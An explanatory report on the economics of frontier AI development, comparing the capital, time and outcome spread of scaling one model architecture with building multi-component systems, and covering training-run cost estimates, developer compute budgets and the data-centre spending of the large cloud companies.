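# The cost, build time and risk of scaling one AI model architecture versus building multi-component AI systems

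## What are the two strategies?

AI developers who want better results can scale one model architecture or build a multi-component system. Scaling means giving one architecture, the blueprint of a neural network, more computing power, data and training. A multi-component system produces answers using several interacting parts, such as models, a search tool, ordinary program code and a checker that rejects bad answers. Nearly every large developer does some of each, so the comparison is between two kinds of spending, often within the same company. This report compares them by the capital a developer spends before getting a result, the time it takes to get one, and how widely the outcome can vary.

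### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. They first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. They then pre-train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples. A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm uses the prediction errors to adjust the model's weights, or parameters, which are the strengths of the connections between the network's artificial neurons. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but does not yet make a good assistant.

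Post-training turns the base model into something usable. Part of it is imitation, where developers train the model on examples of good answers. Another part, reinforcement learning, now uses a lot of computing power. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a repeating loop. The model writes several attempts at each of a batch of problems. A checker scores the attempts, for instance by running the code or comparing the final answer with the right one. An update then makes the better attempts more likely, and the changed model has to write new attempts because the old ones no longer reflect what it would do. Under one common rule, each attempt is compared only with other attempts at the same problem. If they all pass or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, though the developer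 has still paid to generate the text.

Most of the computing in this loop is therefore inference, the running of a trained model to produce output. Gholipour and colleagues found that generation took 49% of the time of a training step on an ordinary workload and 58% on one with longer reasoning; they cite other studies that found between 70% and more than 90%. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the same pattern in the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models. For the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, the shared base took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). Further post-training took about 97,000 GPU-hours for the version that reasons at length and 7,000 for the version that follows instructions without doing so. The reasoning version's attempts averaged over 10,000 tokens each, and the chips that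 computed the updates were idle about three quarters of the time while they waited for text to be generated. Olmo 3 is small by frontier standards, and reinforcement learning may well take a larger share of computing at the leading companies, which seldom publish the breakdown.

After a model is released, every request uses additional inference compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 2025 computing was split roughly evenly between research and development and inference for customers. For Anthropic in the same year, Epoch AI estimates from press reports that research and development compute cost about $4.1 billion and inference $2.7 billion. The research and development share covers far more than the training run that produces the released model. It also includes experiments, synthetic data and models the company never releases.

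### The case for scaling

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argued for spending this way before today's chatbots existed. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He reasoned that computation keeps getting cheaper, but a research project lasts only a few years, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed and look for gains by building in what they know about the problem. In his account, those gains eventually flatten, and a cruder method that can use the much cheaper computation overtakes theirs.

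Sutton gave several examples. In 1997, a program using deep search beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had spent their careers on programs that captured human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In the 1970s, statistical methods won a speech-recognition competition against entries built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and computer vision researchers later replaced hand-designed edge detectors with neural networks. Sutton chose these examples to make a point, and they cannot be used to predict how much a particular training run will improve a model.

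Sutton expects two methods to keep scaling, search and learning, and he doesn't require them to be inside a single network, though people read that into his essay. A system that tries a thousand approaches to a programming task and keeps whatever passes the tests is doing search, so it fits his argument quite well. He objects to expertise that people build in by hand, which either strategy can contain. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025) makes the related point that OpenAI added new training methods, including learning from human feedback, as well as more compute between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5.

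A year after Sutton's historical argument, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) gave developers a quantitative basis for planning in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of widely varying size, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as they added parameters, data or compute. When they changed the network's shape but kept the number of parameters fixed, the error changed by only a few percent. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of one with 48 narrower ones. These results seem to favor spending on larger versions of the same architecture. However, the evidence came almost entirely from one architecture, the transformer, and concerned errors in predicting text rather than performance on the tasks customers pay for.

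Since OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, scaling has also meant using more compute each time a model is used, by letting it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers. Schiestle and Imbrie report a comparison, in round numbers, by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown. Instead of raising the cost of training from $1 billion to $10 billion, a developer could get the same performance on a query by spending 15 cents on it rather than one cent. Schiestle and Imbrie add that heavy use can cancel the saving. On Brown's figures, the $9 billion saved covers the extra 14 cents on about 64 billion queries, or 64 queries each for a billion users, which is roughly how many OpenAI has. The saving may not last long, but the developer spends the money after it knows that the method works and while customers are paying.

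### Systems with several parts

The other strategy is to build what are usually called compound AI systems, a name Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley introduced in their 2024 essay *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems*. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) restates their definition as "systems that tackle AI tasks using multiple interacting components". They argued that the best results increasingly came from such systems rather than from a model working alone. These components include code that combines many answers from the same model, retrievers that fetch relevant documents, and tools that the model can call.

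Later writers have tried to define the boundary more precisely. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, do not count pre-training or fine-tuning alone as building a compound system, since these refine a model without adding anything around it. Schiestle and Imbrie classify a system by how its parts learn. If all the parts learn together in one training routine, the system is a single model, however complicated it is inside. If something outside that routine transforms the data, it is a compound system. This test is clear but very inclusive, because even a template that rewords a user's question before it reaches the model is enough to make the system compound.

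For anyone counting money, a more useful division runs between two kinds of multi-component system, according to whether the parts already exist.

One kind of multi-component system adds an orchestration layer to existing models. This software, which testers often call a harness, calls models and tools, passes information between them and determines when to stop. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) uses two simple examples. In self-refine, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer separately, read each other's answers and revise their own. A small team can build either one on a rented model. The team pays for engineers and inference, but someone else has already paid for pre-training.

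The other kind is a modular architecture, whose parts have separate functions and which the developer must first invent and train. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an example. One network proposed moves, another estimated who was winning, and a tree search used both to look ahead. DeepMind had to train both networks itself, first on records of expert human games and then through self-play. Yann LeCun's proposal for a machine that plans with a learned model of the world is also a modular architecture. A developer may spend years on research before it has a product, so the cost can't be estimated from the low entry price of an orchestration layer.

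### Why the line is hard to draw

Real products fall on a spectrum between the two strategies. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with web access, content processing and a chat interface. Frontier developers now sell a good deal of orchestration themselves. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains how to run several copies of its coding agent as a team, with shared tasks and messages between them. Before Anthropic launched its Fable 5.2 model, one of its engineers used it to run more than 1,000 agents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, according to TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’*. The project needed both an expensive model and an elaborate arrangement of agents, and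 there is no clean way to separate their contributions.

A single model can have many internal parts. A mixture-of-experts model, for example, contains many subnetworks, the "experts", and a gate that sends each input to a few of them. When OpenAI released GPT-4, observers argued over whether it was one model or eight. Schiestle and Imbrie classify such a design as a single model if the gate and the experts learn together in one training run, even if each input uses only an eighth of it, and as a compound system if a separate gate picks among eight models that the developer trained independently. Spending on the jointly trained design therefore belongs to the scaling strategy.

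Techniques can also move from systems into models. Users found that language models did better when prompted to reason step by step, a technique applied from outside the model. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to build this behavior into o1. DeepMind did something similar with AlphaGo Zero, which merged AlphaGo's two networks into one and learned without human games. After three days of training, it beat the earlier AlphaGo 100 games to 0. Schiestle and Imbrie count this as a system collapsing into a model. By their own test, that slightly overstates the change, because AlphaGo Zero still ran a tree search around its network, though the merged network was simpler and better.

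*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes existing definitions of "AI model" as sparse and fragmented, which is a problem now that the European Union's AI Act gives model providers and system providers different obligations. For comparing costs, a workable rule is to classify spending by what it pays for. Spending on compute that improves the weights of one shared network counts as scaling, even when the model practises with tools during reinforcement learning. Spending on the software around a model, repeated calls to it, or separately trained parts counts towards a multi-component system.

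### Capital, time and spread

Capital before the first result means everything a developer has spent, or can no longer avoid spending, by the time it can check whether its approach works at the intended level. The final training run is only a small part of that. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours for Olmo 3, of which 82% went on experiments, failed runs and other development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour for a comparable chip. At that price, Olmo 3's final runs cost about $2 million to $4.5 million and the whole effort $12.5 million to $25 million, excluding chip time for synthetic data. Contractual commitments also count. A take-or-pay contract puts capital at risk well before payment, because the buyer must pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

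This measure is awkward to apply to a start-up that builds an orchestration layer on a rented model, because the start-up paid almost none of the cost of developing that model. Its own spending is the right figure for its investors, but it understates what the technology cost to develop.

Time to the first result runs from the decision to spend until that same check. For a scaled model, it includes experiments, pre-training, post-training and the lead time between ordering computing capacity and being able to use it. Some of these overlap. Small trial runs give early readings, and Kaplan and colleagues could roughly predict how a training run would end from its early stretch, but such forecasts don't count as the first result. An orchestration project starts with a finished model, while a modular architecture may need several rounds of invention before there is a whole system to test.

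Spread of outcomes is how far results vary for the same outlay. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents, holding the tools, prompts and computing budgets equal. Compared with a single agent, teams did 80.8% better on a financial-reasoning task when a central coordinator ran them, and 70.0% worse on a planning task when the agents worked independently. This range overstates the danger to any one developer, who can try a few arrangements on its own task and drop the bad ones. A wide spread is tolerable when testing is inexpensive, but much harder to accept when the developer has to build the whole system before testing it.

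The spread also depends on what the developer measures. Kaplan and colleagues' curves reduce uncertainty about a model's prediction error, but a lender cares whether the model will earn enough to repay the loan. A model can reach its predicted error exactly and still earn less than the company forecast.

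## What does it cost to develop a frontier model?

Companies seldom publish what a model cost to develop, so most available figures are outsiders' estimates. These usually cover only the final training run, because analysts can often work out its size from what the developer discloses. The best evidence for total research compute comes from companies' financial accounts, several of which became public in 2026 through share listings and leaks.

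### The price of a training run

Analysts price a run by counting operations, the individual pieces of arithmetic that the chips perform. Denain and Wu use this formula:

> cost = operations ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak chip speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chip achieves on the model's own arithmetic. It is always well below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Multiplying peak speed by utilisation and by 3,600 seconds gives the operations one chip completes in an hour. Dividing the run's total operations by that figure gives chip-hours, and multiplying chip-hours by the hourly rental price per chip gives the cost in dollars.

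Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ operations. Denain and Wu's standard chip, Nvidia's H800, has a peak speed of 9.89×10¹⁴ operations per second. At 30% utilisation, one chip completes about 1.07×10¹⁸ operations an hour, so the run would need about 468 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $940 million. A cluster of 200,000 such chips would take 98 days.

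The cost estimate depends heavily on chip utilisation and the price per chip-hour, the two inputs outsiders know least about. Denain and Wu assume utilisation between 15% and 35% for pre-training and a price between $1.50 and $3.00 per chip-hour. The highest utilisation and lowest price give about $600 million, while the lowest utilisation and highest price give $2.8 billion. The lower half of that range is probably a better guess for an American developer, because Denain and Wu set their utilisation figures low to account for the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China that has the same peak speed but slower memory and connections.

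Training in 8-bit rather than 16-bit arithmetic would cut the $940 million to about $610 million at equal utilisation, because it raises the same chip's peak speed to 1.513×10¹⁵ operations per second. The Chinese developer MiniMax trained its M2 model this way.

Reinforcement learning, by contrast, raises the cost, because generating text uses the chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their study and 1% to 10% in the appendix, without explaining the difference. Suppose half of the 5×10²⁶ operations were reinforcement learning and the other half ran at 30% utilisation, still at $2 an hour. The run would cost $1.2 billion with reinforcement learning at 20% utilisation, $1.9 billion at 10%, and $3.3 billion at 5%, which is outside the range above. An estimate that applies one utilisation figure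 to a modern reasoning model is therefore likely to be too low.

The cost also depends on the price of a chip-hour, which has been rising. According to the blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, spot prices, the going rate for short rentals, have climbed more than 40% from their low in February 2026. Frontier developers pay more than spot because they need large, secure blocks of chips to protect their model weights and their customers' data. Google, for example, reportedly pays SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 recent Nvidia chips, or about $11 per chip-hour, roughly twice the spot rate. Those chips are around two and a half times as fast as the H800s in the worked example, so the equivalent price is about $4.40 per H800-hour, and the run would cost $2.1 billion. A developer that signed a long contract before the rise would pay much less for the same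 run.

### Why the final run is the smaller part

Denain and Wu tried to measure how much of a developer's research compute goes into final training runs. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. Their new evidence came from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending on research compute.

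Denain and Wu took total spending from the prospectuses and estimated the cost of the final training runs with the formula. They took the number of operations for each released model from Epoch AI's database and matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model some months before launch. To account for uncertain inputs, they ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which drew a value for each input from a plausible distribution, calculated the cost, and repeated this 50,000 times to produce a range of estimates.

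Each draw applied one utilisation figure and one price to all of a company's models. Denain and Wu reasoned that these depend mostly on the market and the period, so an error for one model would probably apply to all of them. If they had drawn the values separately for each model, overestimates and underestimates would have partly cancelled, and the results would have looked more certain than they are.

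The table gives their central results. The last two columns are calculated, and show the ratio of all research compute to final-run compute and the total research compute spending that the $940 million run would imply if its developer had the same ratio.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Research compute ÷ final runs | Implied total for a $940 million run |
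|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 | $9.8 billion |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 | $4.2 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 | $7.6 billion |

Final runs accounted for less than a quarter of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. The share was similar for Olmo 3, whose final runs used 18% of its GPU-hours.

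The individual percentages are uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the cost of training one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo family lowers the share to about 12%, but that is too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its disclosed research compute covers only services bought from other companies. Including the hardware it owns would raise the total and make the final runs a smaller part of it.

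All three figures also measure dollars, which are what matter to anyone raising money, rather than computing operations. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run because they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs, so the final run's share of operations is higher than its share of the cost.

Scaling up the Grok 4 example in this way gives $4.2 billion to $9.8 billion. If the run could cost from $0.6 billion to $2.8 billion, the range widens to between $2.7 billion and $29 billion, which is too wide to plan with. There are other reasons to distrust the method. The shares describe a company's whole output over a year, so they divide a year of research among several released models, and much of that research will also be used for later ones. A company could also double the size of its final run without doubling its experiments, and a follower can skip many experiments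 by imitating the leader.

Spending at other companies suggests that the top of the range is too high for one model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in all of 2025, and Anthropic released more than one generation of frontier model that year. A few billion dollars per generation seems more believable for 2025 than $10 billion.

The money spent before the final run at least goes out in stages, and the developer can change course after each experiment, which a single payment of the same size would not allow.

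### Staff, energy and the billion-dollar forecast

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to include the costs that the formula leaves out. It uses three methods. The simplest multiplies chip-hours by historical cloud prices, much like the formula. Another estimates what a run costs a developer that owns its chips. Because chips still have value when training ends, this method counts only the value they lose during the run, plus electricity. It starts with the chips' value on the day training began and assumes that they lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones appear.

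Training on owned hardware cost about half as much as renting on average. For GPT-4, the most expensive publicly announced model in the data, training on owned hardware cost $40 million, while buying all the hardware outright would have cost $800 million. The $40 million covers the resources used to train GPT-4, and the $800 million is closer to what someone had to commit before GPT-4 could be trained. Renting moves that commitment to a cloud company, which will want to recover it.

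Their third method covered the full development of GPT-3, OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, adding the cost of experiments and research staff pay. Staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total, computing hardware for 47% to 64%, and energy for 2% to 6%. Excluding equity, the staff share fell to between 19% and 33%.

The estimate of staff costs relies on some bold assumptions. Cottier and colleagues counted the contributors named on each model's paper, assumed that most worked on it part-time (the median was a fifth of a full-time job), and applied a median annual pay package of $330,000.

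Those staff shares are now mostly out of date. In Epoch AI's figures for 2025, staff made up 15% of all expenses at MiniMax over nine months and 23% at Z.ai over six. Counting only staff and research compute, which is closer to the older comparison, the shares were 25% and 28%, just below the 2024 range. At the frontier the share has probably fallen further. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). If each cost the company $1 million a year, the payroll would be $5.3 billion, while its compute spending was running at close to $40 billion a year. Payroll would be only about a sixth of the combined cost of staff and research compute. Stock awards could make the staff share higher, since Anthropic's valuation has risen so fast.

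Energy has remained a small share of the cost. If each chip in the Grok 4 example drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the run would use about 655 gigawatt-hours. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $52 million, or under 6% of the $940 million. The rental price already includes this cost because cloud providers build energy and networking into their hourly rates, as Cottier and colleagues point out in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, their summary of the study. Power can still delay a project, usually because a site can't get enough of it.

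Cottier and colleagues' allowance for experiments has held up less well. From a few older models, they assumed that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu's three ratios are all higher, at 4.4, 8.1 and 10.4. Part of the gap comes from comparing operations with dollars, and part from comparing one model with a company's whole year of research. Even so, a budget for a 2025 model based on the older multiplier would probably have been too small.

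From 2016 to 2023, the owner's cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4 times a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the cost would rise from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Comparing Grok 4 with the forecast requires converting its $940 million rental price into an owner's cost. Halving it gives about $470 million for July 2025, when the trend line stood at roughly $310 million. At the same growth rate, the cost of a run would reach $1 billion in about May 2026, some eight months earlier than forecast. The uncertainty in utilisation alone is larger than that gap, so the forecast looks about right and perhaps slightly low.

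Industry executives expected a billion-dollar training run sooner. Cottier and colleagues quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about half that on all its final runs that year. By the second quarter of 2026, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) was describing the development of a leading model as "a multi-billion-dollar proposition". That description covers the whole effort rather than one run, so it is consistent with the scaled-up example but doesn't show whether the billion-dollar run arrived on schedule.

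### How Anthropic and OpenAI divide their compute

Anthropic's filings for its share sale have made it the best-documented frontier developer. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) uses reported figures and estimates to work out how the company divided its compute in the first half of the year.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
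|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude (estimate, at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (estimate, at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Serving customers took at most 27% of compute in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier. Training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), a Swedish account of Financial Times reporting, put the share for paying customers at about 25% in November.

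The share of Anthropic's compute that went to customers fell while its revenue rose fourteenfold, though many people had expected that share to grow as AI companies found more customers. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years* estimates that OpenAI now spends around half its compute or more on inference, up from a quarter in 2024. Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its computing power, so the 27% partly reflects a choice to use scarce chips for research instead of serving more customers.

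The $5.93 billion covers Anthropic's own use of Claude as well as training. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, according to Financial Express. OpenAI has the same growing expense. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October that the cost of the coding agents used by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was roughly doubling each month. These agents are multi-component systems, with models running inside a harness, but the company pays for them to build its next model. Running such systems is therefore a growing part of the cost of scaling a model.

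Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's 2025 spending on research compute and inference totaled $6.8 billion. Anthropic's draft prospectus reported $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Inc. Russia, which cited Reuters. The estimate was about 7% too low, a small error compared with the fourfold uncertainty in the cost of a single training run. Analysts can apparently estimate a company's total spending much more accurately than the cost of any one model.

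OpenAI's figures come from leaks and investor presentations, and they are harder to interpret. The journalist Ed Zitron obtained the company's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified, and published the totals in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (2026). According to Jacobs's summary, *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, and $10.59 billion of the 2025 total went to Microsoft, OpenAI's main cloud supplier. The cost of revenue, which is largely the cost of answering paying customers' requests, rose from $2.65 billion to $7.5 billion.

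On these lines, OpenAI spent two and a half times as much on research as on serving customers, whereas Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's 2025 computing was split about evenly between the two. Both can be right, because the research line includes salaries and stock pay as well as computing. The comparison also depends heavily on where OpenAI records the cost of answering ChatGPT's free users, who are the majority. The 2024 figures are easier to reconcile. Epoch AI's estimate of $5 billion for research compute would be 64% of OpenAI's research spending that year, and staff would account for much of the rest.

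Only totals and margins are available for 2026. OpenAI had $5.7 billion of revenue and a $9.3 billion operating loss in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*, so its costs were about $15 billion. Its 39% gross margin implies that it spent about $3.5 billion of this on serving customers. Stock compensation accounted for more than $2.3 billion.

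OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, costs of nearly $21 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The published third-quarter figures don't divide computing between research and customers, so there is no OpenAI equivalent of Anthropic's 27%.

### How fast the spending is growing

Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (November 18, 2026). Anthropic's accounts show an increase from $433 million in 2023 to $7.33 billion in 2025, a little over fourfold a year. Growth was faster in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion, up 382% from a year earlier, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026).

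Some of that increase paid for higher prices rather than more computing. Anthropic said it bought $5 billion of the quarter's capacity through short-term commitments, at significantly higher prices than under contracts lasting several years. It blamed this extra expense for turning an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third, and it expects to use even more short-term compute. About half of the company's bill that quarter was at the high end of the formula's price per chip-hour.

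These growth rates are not comparable with Cottier and colleagues' 2.4 times a year, which was for individual training runs, because a company's total also includes experiments, more models and many more customers. But they are faster than the growth in supply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the computing power of newly sold AI chips at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Two companies can outpace that for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips or paying more for each one, but not indefinitely.

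OpenAI's plans assume that its compute spending will grow more slowly after 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI describes as triple the 2025 figure. In July the company projected spending about $856 billion on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Starting from $50 billion, spending would have to grow about 65% a year to reach that total. If it kept tripling each year, the five-year total would be about $6 trillion.

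Even the slower plan is 43% above the target of around $600 billion that OpenAI gave investors in February. Stan cautions that the earlier target may have covered only compute, in which case some of the increase comes from a change in what is counted. The rest would be a rise in OpenAI's cost estimate of up to $256 billion in five months, roughly seven times the revenue it expects for 2026.

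## How much capital do data centres need, and who provides it?

When a developer rents its chips, the data centre's owner pays the up-front cost. The owner usually builds relying on the developer's commitment to pay rent for years, and these commitments are the largest sums that scaling puts at risk.

### What a one-gigawatt data centre costs

Builders measure an AI data centre by the electrical power it can use. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that a typical one-gigawatt site would cost $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership, which combines the running costs with a yearly share of the up-front spending. Epoch AI assumed that an American cloud company owns the site, fills it with Nvidia's GB200 servers and buys power from the grid. The gigawatt counts only the power for the computing equipment.

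To get a single yearly figure, Epoch AI multiplies the up-front cost of each kind of asset by a capital recovery factor. A bank does the same calculation to set equal repayments on a mortgage:

> capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here r is the yearly return the company's investors require and n is the asset's life in years. Epoch AI's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, which last longer. A billion dollars of servers therefore costs $240 million a year, and a billion dollars of buildings costs $130 million. With running costs, the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. Working back from these figures gives roughly $24 billion of up-front spending on servers and networking, and $14 billion on the building, its cooling and its power equipment.

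Electricity is a small part of the yearly cost, as it was for a training run. Epoch AI assumes that the servers draw 71% of full power on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents. On those assumptions, electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The useful life of the servers matters far more. The site would cost about $13 billion a year if the servers lasted three years, and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

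Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a higher estimate, $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Both estimates include $14 billion for everything except computing hardware, so they differ only in the price of the hardware. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, because some of that power never reaches a server. Press reports seldom specify which measure they use, and the choice changes the cost per gigawatt by about a third.

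For Grok 4, building the cluster would cost about ten times as much as the training run. A cluster of 200,000 chips drawing 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, needs 280 megawatts. At $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, it would cost about $9 billion to build, compared with an estimated $940 million for the run.

### What the cloud companies are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and Google's parent, Alphabet, do most of this building. Their capital expenditure, the money they spend up front on long-lived assets, has risen faster than almost anyone forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects four of these companies' October plans for 2026: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195 billion to $205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135 billion to $145 billion at Meta. These plans total $720 billion to $740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January.

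Oracle's spending is harder to add to the total because its financial year ends in May. It spent $55.7 billion in the last financial year, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). It expects to spend about $70 billion in the current one, according to 鲍 and 张's *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, a Chinese account of OpenAI's spending plans. The five companies will therefore spend roughly $780 billion to $810 billion in 2026. In January, analysts had expected about $485 billion.

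At Epoch AI's estimated cost per gigawatt, the companies' $800 billion would build 21 gigawatts of data centres. The actual capacity must be lower, because the $800 billion also covers Amazon's warehouses and everything else the companies build.

None of the companies has published a dollar figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely for the four largest spenders alone. Bank of America estimates $1.163 trillion, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If that shortfall is the gap between capital expenditure and the cash their businesses generate, the companies would still pay for about 86% of that expenditure themselves.

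Until this year, the same five companies could pay for all their capital expenditure from operating cash flow, which is the cash a business brings in before it invests anything. In June, Epoch AI compared the companies' operating cash flow with their cash capital expenditure over 12 quarters. Operating cash flow had grown about 23% a year and capital expenditure about 70%. Extending both trends, Epoch AI projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, give or take a quarter depending on which quarter the trend lines start from.

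The five companies' spending overtook their cash flow in the third quarter, as Epoch AI had projected. Between January and September they spent $556.9 billion and brought in $542.9 billion, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* put third-quarter spending at $230 billion and cash flow at $199 billion. Together, the two sets of figures imply a surplus of about $17 billion in the first half of the year.

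Its dates for individual companies were less accurate. On trend, free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, would have turned negative at Alphabet in early 2027 and at Meta in the third quarter of 2027. Alphabet's was instead negative $9.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, partly because it built up stocks of chips for sale and paid a European fine. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reported that Meta's also turned negative that quarter and that its shares fell sharply. Microsoft is the only one of the five whose business still generates enough cash to cover its capital expenditure.

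The $14 billion gap over nine months is small beside spending of $557 billion, but the companies need more than that from outside. They also paid shareholders $50.6 billion, even after cutting share buybacks by 83%. By June they had raised $255 billion through bonds and new shares, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Presumably much of this was for later spending, refinancing old debt and buying stakes in AI developers. Meta plans to sell another $97.5 billion of shares.

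Oracle's finances are the most stretched. Its capital expenditure was 174% of its operating cash flow last year, and the ratings agency S&P cut its credit rating to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

The companies have also committed to more than $3 trillion of spending, made up of about $1.3 trillion in future leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Google's share is over $1 trillion, about eight times what it was a year ago. Some of the money is for energy, content licences and consumer devices, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years, so the total is a poor guide to any one year's spending.

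### How a developer finances chips it cannot buy

Anthropic could not have paid for its data centres the way Microsoft does. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion plan to build computing infrastructure in the United States. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly all of that sum to debt from outside investors. The chips and the buildings to house them had separate financing.

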